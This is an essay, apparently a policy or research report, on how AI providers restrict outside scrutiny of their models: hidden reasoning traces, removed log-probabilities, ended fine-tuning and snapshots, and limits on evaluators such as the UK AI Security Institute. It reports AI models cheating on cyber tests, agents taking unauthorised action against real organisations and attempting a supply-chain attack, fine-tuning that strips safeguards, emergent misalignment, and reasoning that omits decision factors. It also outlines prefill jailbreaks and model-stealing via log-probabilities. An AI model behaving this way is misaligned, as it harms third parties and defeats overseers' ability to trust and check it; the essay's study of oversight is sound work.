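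| Uncertainty: scores that show how far people agree | Confusion of the model's confidence with public agreement |
| Multilinguality: separate tests for each language | Unnoticed gaps, such as 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word and 0.97 for the same insult in English |
| Independence: open-source code and no control by a single company | Closure by one company, and circular evaluation |
| Transparency: open models, training data and labelling instructions | Biases that outsiders could measure but not explain |
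| Legitimacy: a definition worked out with affected communities | Reliance on one company's idea of toxicity |
| Accountability: continuous outside audits and published corrections | Errors that stayed in use without a documented remedy |
| Sustainability: money from several institutions | Loss of the service when its only funder left |

Only independence and sustainability deal directly with the closure. Transparency would have lessened its effects, because others could have run the published models. Version numbers would have revealed the unannounced retraining, but they are little use by themselves once nobody can obtain those versions.

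Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy. To judge a comment in context, a tool needs data on who wrote it and to whom, and publishing details about the people who label comments could expose them too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also name funding as a problem, because research grants run out long before a tool stops needing maintenance. They did not estimate the cost, test a successor against the requirements or consult widely outside the research community. They want affected groups to help revise the requirements, which seems necessary because one of the ten requirements is that those groups should help define toxicity.

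### Handing a retired tool to a custodian

A provider that no longer wants to run a tool can transfer it to another organisation. Meta started Dynabench, a platform where people write questions designed to catch out AI models. In 2022 it transferred the platform to MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks, instead of shutting it down. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw could do something similar with Perspective or help fund a successor. They also want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group that could take custody of retired tools.

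Perspective would probably be harder to hand over, because whoever took on the full service would need servers for a very large number of requests and staff to keep the model up to date. A custodian could support research much more cheaply by keeping fixed copies of the models and letting researchers run them. These copies would be useful because nobody updated them, so the custodian would not have to keep up with new slang. Nor would it have to moderate comments for newspapers.

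A custodian also needs some independence from the companies whose models researchers test with the tool. MLCommons includes members from academia and civil society as well as industry, but it is organized under a US tax category for business associations. Giving a tool to such a body protects it if a single company withdraws, but protects it less well from the shared interests of the industry.

### Whether research is better off without Perspective

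There is a case for welcoming the closure. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of incivility. At the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score, which combines the share of uncivil tweets it caught with the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil, was 0.33 out of 1. Another study found that Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), people spent less time on social media feeds when toxic content was removed.

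Researchers knew about many of these problems but kept using Perspective because it was free and widely used. While it was available, an author could justify choosing it by citing earlier papers. After the closure, authors will have to decide what they want to measure and find a tool that measures it. Hartmann and colleagues see the closure as an opportunity, and much of their paper supports the view that Perspective should have had a smaller role in research.

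Perspective's record may look worse than its rivals' because Jigsaw published so much about it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that no comparable evidence exists for closed competitors and that their account may neglect cases where Perspective worked well. It also failed worst at tasks Jigsaw had not designed it for. A newspaper that used the scores to choose which comments moderators read first could tolerate many errors that would ruin a study of hate speech.

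Researchers might also replace Perspective with something no better, such as a commercial language model whose version and instructions for judging toxicity they don't record. Their results would then be as hard to reproduce as those they had criticised.

The argument for closing Perspective best supports ending its use in new studies. Jigsaw could have discouraged that use while keeping a frozen version available for checking old studies. Researchers would have had the same reason to develop better measures and could still have found out which published results were wrong.

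## Outputs and controls removed from public APIs

Perspective is closing altogether, but a provider can also keep a model online and remove some of what outsiders use to check it. Four features let outsiders learn more about a model than its final answers reveal:

- A reasoning trace is the text a model generates on its way to an answer. A tester can look for cases where the trace and the answer disagree.
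- Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to pick each possible next word. A tester can find out whether changing the name on a CV made the model less likely to recommend the applicant, even if it recommended them both times.
- Fine-tuning lets a tester train the model on a few harmful examples and see whether its safeguards survive.
- Fixed snapshots let a tester repeat a published experiment on the same version of the model.

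### What providers show of a model's reasoning

In an online discussion in early 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, described a simple use of traces. When the model wrote that it needed to look up several things to understand a problem but then didn't look them up, the user could see this and interrupt. Anthropic's researchers have used similar contradictions to look for deception, according to the company's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025).

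OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now withhold the raw reasoning of the models they host.

| Provider | Raw reasoning in the past | What API customers can see now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not offered on its hosted reasoning models | A summary, on request |
| Google | In the API in early 2025, and on its AI Studio website until May 2025 | A summary, on request |
| Anthropic | With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025 | A summary, on request for newer models and by default for older ones |

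Anthropic has gone from showing the most reasoning to hiding even the summary by default. It launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with visible reasoning as a "research preview" and said it would reconsider this choice for later models. The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, returned summaries instead. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) also records this change. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* then still told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows that by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text unless the customer asked for a summary.

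That is now the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and all later models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and several recent models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. A separate model writes the summaries. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't check that without the raw text.

OpenAI never gave customers the raw reasoning of its hosted models, so withholding it does not count as a withdrawal. As of June 2026, OpenAI offers summaries instead (*Reasoning models*), though some customers may first have to verify their organisation. Users found that one summary setting had returned nothing since 27 March, and a respondent in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reproduced the fault on several models. Anyone can, however, read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for people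 to run themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for the reasoning they hide. In June 2026 a participant in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* complained about "not being able to read the tokens you are paying for".

### Developers' objections and the companies' replies

Google removed access to its models' raw reasoning in two steps. In January 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* described how developers could get a model's thoughts through the API. Google then disabled this API access but kept showing the reasoning in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. In May, it replaced the raw text in AI Studio with summaries, which it also added to the API.

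Developers objected in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. Several had used the reasoning to adjust their instructions to the model. One wrote that the reasoning contained criticism of their work that the final answer avoided, and that without it they had to guess whether the model had understood them. Another asked Google to let users turn the summaries on or off.

Google's first reply acknowledged that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug instructions and check the model's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, then wrote in the same thread that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and that restoring them in AI Studio was "something we can explore". He defended the change in the consumer Gemini app, saying very few people read the reasoning there.

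VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that Kilpatrick had called the change "purely cosmetic", which makes him sound more dismissive than he was. He was responding to complaints that Gemini's answers had got worse, and meant that the model still reasoned in full before its reasoning was summarised. Google was still offering developers summaries through the API 16 months later, in September 2026.

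Claude Code's users objected to two changes in 2026. One affected what the tool showed of its actions, rather than its reasoning. It stopped listing the files it was reading and showed only a count, such as "Read 3 files". A developer with a large codebase wanted the file names in order to see within seconds whether the tool was looking in the wrong place. A blind developer who used a screen reader said they could not skim the detailed view, so the change left them with either no information or far too much.

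Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that models now worked for much longer without interruption and that their output could overwhelm a terminal window. He said that staff had tried the new display for over a month and that most users preferred it, but that it had "missed the mark" for some. Anthropic changed the tool's "verbose" mode to show file names without the reasoning. Some users still wanted a separate setting.

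The other change hid the summaries of Claude's reasoning. In April Cherny described it as a "UI-only change", made because most people did not look at them. It also made the tool faster, because it no longer had to wait for summaries, and users could turn them back on. This answers the worry that Claude had started reasoning less, but people who read the summaries to catch mistakes lose them unless they find the setting. In late May, developers at workshops in London still raised the missing reasoning. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, called the system "incredibly secure".

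### Whether providers should hide the reasoning

The companies' technical documentation gives only brief reasons for hiding raw reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says OpenAI shows only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse. The fuller case is that rivals could use raw reasoning to copy the model, that it may contain dangerous text, and that showing it would create pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks good.

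Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that a competitor could use raw reasoning traces for distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its output. But VentureBeat also describes experiments in which models trained on false reasoning and correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected reasoning. If the same is true of large commercial models, a rival could do nearly as well with the final answers, which providers still sell. It may not be, and a company with an expensive model has good reason to avoid the risk. Distillation is a plausible reason to hide traces from competitors, but a weaker reason to hide them from everyone.

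The claim that traces can contain dangerous text has better support. Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude's reasoning might occasionally include harmful material about weapons or cyberattacks, even when the final answer was harmless. But it dealt with this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by encrypting the harmful part and showing the rest. A similar filter on today's models would have to be more accurate, because a single missed passage could do more damage. It also wouldn't stop people from studying harmless-looking reasoning to learn how to get past a model's safeguards, another risk that Anthropic raised.

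The most interesting claim is the one about training, that hiding the reasoning keeps it honest. Anthropic suggested that models might learn to conceal their thoughts if they learned in training that people would see them, but called this "much more speculative". Commercial pressure seems a more likely problem. Anthropic had left Claude's reasoning out of its character training, and expected some users to find the reasoning cold or frustrating. A company that gets enough such complaints may start training the reasoning to be more pleasant, which would make it worse evidence of what the model is doing.

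Anthropic showed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a provider can publish a model's reasoning without training that reasoning to please readers. A provider that hides the reasoning can still train it for some other purpose, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

Outsiders lose evidence when companies withdraw reasoning traces, even if those traces are unreliable. A trace in which a model plans to cheat on a test is worth investigating, whether or not other traces leave such plans out. But there are good reasons not to treat a clean trace as proof of good behaviour. Anthropic found that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning, and concluded that monitoring that reasoning could not support strong arguments for a model's safety. Kambhampati doubts that the text is a reliable guide to how a model solves problems at all.

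Giving vetted researchers restricted access would address most of these concerns. A contract could forbid them to train models on the traces, and a cap on downloads would make copying harder. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities already handle hazardous text. A small audience would also put less pressure on the provider to make the reasoning presentable, although a published finding could still embarrass it. Anthropic's earlier offer of full text through its sales team suggests that the technical obstacles are modest. Deciding who does the vetting is harder, because a provider that chooses its own researchers can leave out its critics. The scheme also wouldn't help ordinary developers who want to debug their products.

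### Log-probabilities and other controls

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an API can report the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a tester asks a model whether to interview a job applicant, then changes only the name on the CV. The answer is "yes" both times, so the answers alone don't reveal that the name made a difference. But the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.70 (about −0.05 to −0.36 as log-probabilities).

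The same numbers can give away part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the fact that a model calculates its scores for all tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. In the final step, with *h* for that list and *W* for a fixed table of parameters, the scores are

*scores = W × h*

If *h* contains 1,000 numbers, the scores for 100,000 tokens can vary in only 1,000 independent ways. Someone who collects scores for enough different prompts can learn the length of *h* by counting those ways. They can also reconstruct *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation.

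OpenAI reported log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but another setting let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Researchers used this setting to bring tokens into the reported list and work out their original scores. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, but not the rest of the models' parameters. OpenAI then stopped customers from combining the two features in this way, which did not require removing log-probabilities altogether.

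It is less clear whether newer reasoning models return log-probabilities. An example response in OpenAI's guide has an empty field for them, but the example request had not asked for them. Log-probabilities would also be less useful for testing such a model, because once it has reasoned its way to "yes", the probability of writing "yes" may be close to 1, even if it would have reached "no" on another attempt.

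A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. A few hundred attempts would detect a fall in an answer's frequency from 95% to 70%, but measuring an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts takes thousands of requests. On recent Claude models, this method also misses some rare continuations. Anthropic has fixed a setting called top_p at 0.99, so the API drops the least likely tokens, whose combined probability is at most 1%, before the model picks one. Customers can no longer raise this setting to 1. They also can't lower the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to make answers more repeatable.

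Anthropic has removed two further controls that are useful for testing. Customers could once write the opening of Claude's answer and let the model continue. A tester could begin an answer with "Sure, here is how" and see whether the model went on to help with a dangerous request. Claude 4.6 and later models reject these prewritten openings. Anthropic may have had security reasons, since attackers can use the same technique. More recently, Anthropic told some customers in a notice on its support site that the API would return an error if they edited an earlier message but kept the reasoning that followed it. Testers can still change one message to see what difference it makes, but they have to discard the later reasoning first.

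### Fine-tuning

OpenAI's three-stage closure of self-serve fine-tuning (7 May 2026, 2 July 2026 and 6 January 2027) is especially awkward for researchers. They often fine-tune a model for one paper and then move on, so the July stage, which excluded customers with no recent use, could shut out even those who had published important results. The May stage had already shut out anyone who wanted to check those results but had never used fine-tuning.

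Safety researchers have made important discoveries with this access. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's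 intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

OpenAI's timetable gives no reason for the closure, but these studies suggest a possible one, since anyone with a few dollars could use fine-tuning to weaken a model's safeguards. The second study matters even if customers can no longer do this, because providers also train their own models, and a flaw in their training data might have similarly unexpected effects. Researchers can continue this work on models whose weights are public. Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in one such model, but researchers can't assume that OpenAI's newer models would react the same way.

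Existing fine-tuned models won't last much longer either. In July, a developer on OpenAI's forum listed the chat models that would remain after every shutdown OpenAI had announced by then. Four of them supported fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down all four on 14 January 2027, along with the models customers have made from them. A customer who starts a training job just before the January deadline for new jobs can therefore use the resulting model for little more than a week.

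### Fixed snapshots

A snapshot lets a researcher rule out model changes as the cause of a different result. Claude Code users had trouble doing this in spring 2026, when many reported that the tool had become worse at programming. In its account of the problem, Anthropic described several changes to the tool, including a new default for how much the model reasoned and changed instructions. The changes reached users at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognise, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the faults at first. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about the faults, telling Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented their causes. A user who could run the same model with fixed settings outside Claude Code could have checked whether the model or the tool was responsible.

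The January shutdown will prevent that kind of comparison for much of the research on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced it on 14 October, three months ahead, although it normally promises six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all the retiring models. That may work well for a business that sorts support tickets, but a researcher can't use GPT-6 Luna to test whether a published claim about GPT-4o was true.

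Suppose a reader suspects in February 2027 that the 20% figure in the insecure code study depended on the choice of questions. Until 14 January, anyone who still had one of the original fine-tuned models could have checked by asking it new questions. After that, the reader would have to test a different model, and a low rate of alarming answers could mean either that the original researchers were wrong or that the two models differ. The reader could not repeat the original scoring exactly either, because Betley and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

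Researchers can reduce the damage by saving their prompts, settings, complete answers and log-probabilities before the shutdown. Others could then rescore the answers with a new judge or look for errors in the analysis. But they could not add a control the original team forgot, or measure how often the model repeats an answer, unless OpenAI keeps the weights and gives them access to the model.

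## How much access an evaluation needs, and when it has been refused

A researcher who tests a model through its public API has the same controls as any other customer, and loses them when other customers do. Third-party evaluators sometimes get more access, including to unreleased models. How much access they need depends on what they are trying to show. A few questions may be enough to show that a model will help with a cyberattack, but showing that it can't is much harder, because the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask.

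### From the public API to training records and staff

Charnock and colleagues describe access in three parts: what evaluators may do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. These can vary independently, so an evaluator might be free to inspect a model's internal computation but have only three days to do it.

An evaluator without access before release tests the public product, with its safeguards on and a limit on the number of requests. When the model refuses a request, the evaluator learns little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The request limit may also leave the evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is already available to the public.

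Black-box access before release gives the provider time to act on what the evaluator finds. The provider can also let evaluators query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, or switch off the filters around it. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access, since the evaluator sees only text. If the text includes the model's reasoning, the evaluator has a better chance of telling whether the model failed at a task or declined to try it.

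With grey-box access, an evaluator can use log-probabilities to measure small differences with fewer samples. With white-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model and use its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Gradients allow the evaluator to search systematically for an input that defeats a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could see a model's internal state attacked it more effectively than testers who could only send queries.

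Even with full access to a model, evaluators learn little about how the company trained it or decides when to release it. To learn more, they need records such as descriptions of the training data and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff, which evaluators embedded in the company can get.

| Access | What an evaluator can detect | What can stay hidden |
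|---|---|---|
| Public product, after release | Harmful answers that ordinary users can get | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| Black-box, before release, safeguards off | Dangerous abilities, while the provider can still act on them | Abilities that no prompt happened to bring out |
| Grey-box | Small changes in behaviour, with fewer samples | Abilities that appear only after further training |
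| White-box | Abilities that fine-tuning brings out, and weaknesses that queries alone would miss | How the company trained the model |
| Training and test records | Gaps in the company's own tests | Practices that nobody recorded |
| Staff and governance records | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Whatever staff don't know or won't tell |

Evaluators need enough time at every level of access. The longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 business days, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too short to build a difficult test. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest cyber test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so it had to prepare long before it knew which models it would be able to test.

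### False negatives and false positives

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability the model has (a false negative) or overestimate the model's abilities (a false positive). AISI's Zero Energy test provides an example of how each can arise.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details for it, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's median time as 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429.

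If an evaluator with less time had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of the successful runs would have counted as failures. With a limit of a few hours, every run might have failed. The evaluator could then have wrongly reported that GPT-6 Astra was unable to break into the network. AISI had also arranged for the models' safeguards to be off. With them on, the models might have refused the task, and AISI would have learned about their refusals instead of their abilities. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, but even that isn't conclusive, because AISI warns that more money, better supporting software or human guidance could improve results on this test.

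The same test may also have produced false positives. A router in the simulated network was misconfigured, so a model could disguise its traffic as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Someone who knew only the success rate would overestimate the models' ability to attack a properly configured network. AISI found and disclosed the fault.

Cheating can have a similar effect. In a July post, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the test files, for instance, passes without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can catch this by reading the record of each run, then correct the test and run it again, but this takes time. Providers also benefit from giving them that time, since a false positive makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

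### How much confidence an audit can give

An auditor who examines a whole company also has to rely on that company for much of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They want auditors to have more access at higher levels, drawing on the model's internals, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

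| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Access mainly to a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
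| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out deception on any matter of substance | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it never trains a model to make its reasoning look good. An auditor at AAL-1 might read the company's description of its training and question the people responsible. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare their answers with internal records. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the company had not done such training elsewhere and left it out of the records. This is one reason an auditor might need to see how the company used all its computing power.

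AAL-1 would be an improvement for the many evaluators who get only ordinary users' access. Some of the paper's co-authors work for Apollo Research and METR, which already carry out outside assessments and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The paper does acknowledge that no one can yet deliver the two highest levels.

Charnock and colleagues say black-box access may be enough to evaluate a minor update to a model. They suggest grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a dramatic jump or when the decision to release depends on the results. They link these levels to the three standards of access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

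This scheme has a problem if the company alone applies it. The company has to judge how capable a model is before the outside evaluation begins, and it will base that judgement on its own tests. If those tests miss a capability, the company will classify the model as a minor update and give outsiders too little access to discover the mistake. Evaluators could reduce this risk by starting with a short test of every model and asking for deeper access if the results surprise them.

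### The security argument for refusing access

The security case against giving evaluators more access has three premises:

1. Wider access makes a leak more likely.
2. A leak could cause grave harm.
3. Safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.

Wider access does create more opportunities for leaks, including leaks of a model's design or the weaknesses of its filters. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge all these risks but consider a leak by an evaluator unlikely. They also mention the damage to a company's reputation if troubling findings become public, but that isn't a security reason to keep the findings secret.

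The likelihood of a leak depends on what the evaluator gets. Someone who sends questions to a model on the company's servers never holds a copy of its weights, so fear of theft justifies tight control over the weights but not refusing to let evaluators query the model.

The possible harm is easier to establish, at least for cyberattacks. The two OpenAI models in the Zero Energy test devised new techniques and built their own tools. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that progress in such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The simulated company had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons. Even so, a company has good reason to worry about who can use such a model without safeguards.

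But grave harm is also a reason to allow testing. If a model is dangerous enough that a leak would be disastrous, releasing it with a weakness that an outside evaluator could have found would be disastrous too. A provider that refuses access lowers the risk of a leak but may raise the risk of releasing the model with such a weakness.

The argument therefore depends mostly on safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe many that other industries already use, including accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and reading rooms where staff escort visitors. A provider can also offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, which lets evaluators analyse a model's internals without obtaining its weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers.

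Neither paper measures how often these protections fail when evaluators work with advanced AI. Some of the more ambitious tools are also immature. A secure enclave, for example, lets an evaluator analyse a model on protected hardware without seeing its weights, but all parties have to be online at the same time, and such tools still handle very large computations poorly. Companies also need experienced staff to run the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues qualify their optimism with "likely", and the evidence doesn't support much more confidence than that.

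A dispute in June 2026 offers some evidence that governments, too, can accept safeguards as sufficient. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon and other companies had warned that people could jailbreak the models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided the safeguards were good enough to let more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5.

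The US government had therefore accepted that many outsiders could use a dangerous model under agreed conditions. It had not necessarily approved the deeper access that evaluators want, and it was concerned about who the users were. Semafor reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China. That concern supports careful vetting, but it would be hard to extend to every foreign evaluator.

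The most serious difficulty for evaluators is that an AI agent can do damage during a test even if everyone involved is honest. These safeguards mostly don't address that risk. In the summer, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A follow-up post in October examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. AISI had also learned in April that an agent in one of its isolated test environments could work out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Reading rooms and confidentiality agreements would not have prevented any of this.

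### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had unusually good access until the summer. It was the only government body outside the US to receive the original Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Its exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 was therefore a marked change. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a *Financial Times* report that similar organisations in the US had received the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, like the UK body, didn't have it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

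Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro, he said Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke to companies including Anthropic every day and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete presented the exclusion as a general rule for foreign organisations rather than one aimed at AISI, but he did not explain the rule. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

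A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House wanted US authorities to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before AISI did. The request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither company would comment, and the White House didn't reply.

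A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources had already said that the government had to approve the lists of commercial partners that could use the companies' most advanced models, though the White House called participation voluntary.

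The official's reason makes some sense, because US officials will want to repair any flaws a new model can find in American government systems before anyone else can look for them. But it supports only a short delay, and only if AISI's access would add meaningful risk, which is doubtful when many American organisations already have the model. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 might have been a better reason for caution, but neither the US official nor Anthropic is reported to have mentioned it.

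The policy also risks losing useful results. The Star puts the British government's funding for AISI at £360 million, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million this year. The two figures may not cover the same period, but the gap is large. AISI could probably have helped US officials find out whether a model threatens American systems.

Unnamed British officials told the *Financial Times* that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Delegates from national AI safety institutes had met in Seoul after the June export controls and asked for earlier information from the US government before it took similar steps (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thought the exclusion was only the beginning, and that any British AI strategy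 relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

The exclusion reported in September didn't last long. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the US had withdrawn its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked with the US to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The public evidence for these events varies in quality.

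| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 at its launch | De Zoete's letter, and Anthropic's statement that only US organisations had the model | On the record |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete and the Cabinet Office | On the record |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models | Politico's sources, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Unnamed sources in two countries |
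| The US wanted to secure its own systems first | A senior US official who spoke to Politico | One unnamed official |
| The US withdrew the request | The *Telegraph* | Consistent with Narayan's announcement, but without a named US source |
| AISI is testing the latest generation of models | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon | On the record |
| AISI has received Mythos 5.1 | No named source | Not established |

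Narayan also used the word "retain", and, as The Indian Express observed, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the White House made its request and the companies released few models while it was in force.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the interruption lasted 17 days. This matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual restriction may have been longer. Even 17 days is a long time for an institute that once had less than a week to test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, and if AISI missed its chance to test them before release, regaining access in October would have been too late.

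AISI's work with OpenAI has clearly continued, since AISI could not have run the Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards off without OpenAI's permission. The reports don't establish whether AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute has said it plans to run the Zero Energy test on other companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still argue that AISI should depend less on early access, because it has no legal power to demand such access. They suggest it should also help British testing firms to grow and do more research on ways to verify claims about AI.

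### When a pause for safety is legitimate

Anthropic had restricted outside testing for a different reason earlier in the summer. Its models had breached real organisations during cyber tests, so it halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, later resuming them. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes the halt and reports that Anthropic also paused some of its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

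Here the danger was to organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test, whereas the security argument is about what evaluators might leak. Protecting those organisations matters more than letting an evaluator finish its work. Outside testing also plausibly contributed to the problem, since ITPro named Irregular, a company that tests AI models, as the source of the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

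A provider could still use an accident as an excuse to deny evaluators access. Outsiders can judge whether it has by looking at the reason it gives, the scope of the pause in access and the conditions for ending it.

The reason for restricting access should be public and specific enough to check. "Security" by itself could justify almost anything. Anthropic's reason was much better, because it had disclosed actual breaches. The only public explanation for the UK's exclusion came from an unnamed official, and the company that withheld Mythos 5.1 gave AISI no explanation.

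The scope of a suspension should match the danger. Agents that can use hacking tools and might reach the internet pose a risk that a written biology test doesn't, so an accident with such agents is no reason to stop the test. Evaluators could also continue to study the records of earlier runs. If the provider's own staff do equally dangerous work, they should stop that work too. Anthropic's pause in some of its training counts in its favour, because the company restricted its own work as well as the evaluators'.

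The June export order was far too broad. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, who were among the people best able to limit the harm the models might do. The government lifted the order less than three weeks later.

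Conditions for ending a pause are harder to set. The provider can list the repairs it requires, such as blocking every route from the test to the internet and adding a monitor that can stop a run, and name someone outside the company to confirm them. A fixed end date would be a mistake if the test environment might still be unsafe by then, but the provider can set a date for reviewing progress so that the pause doesn't continue through neglect. The reported White House request was due to end when the US review was complete, but there was no public deadline for the review.

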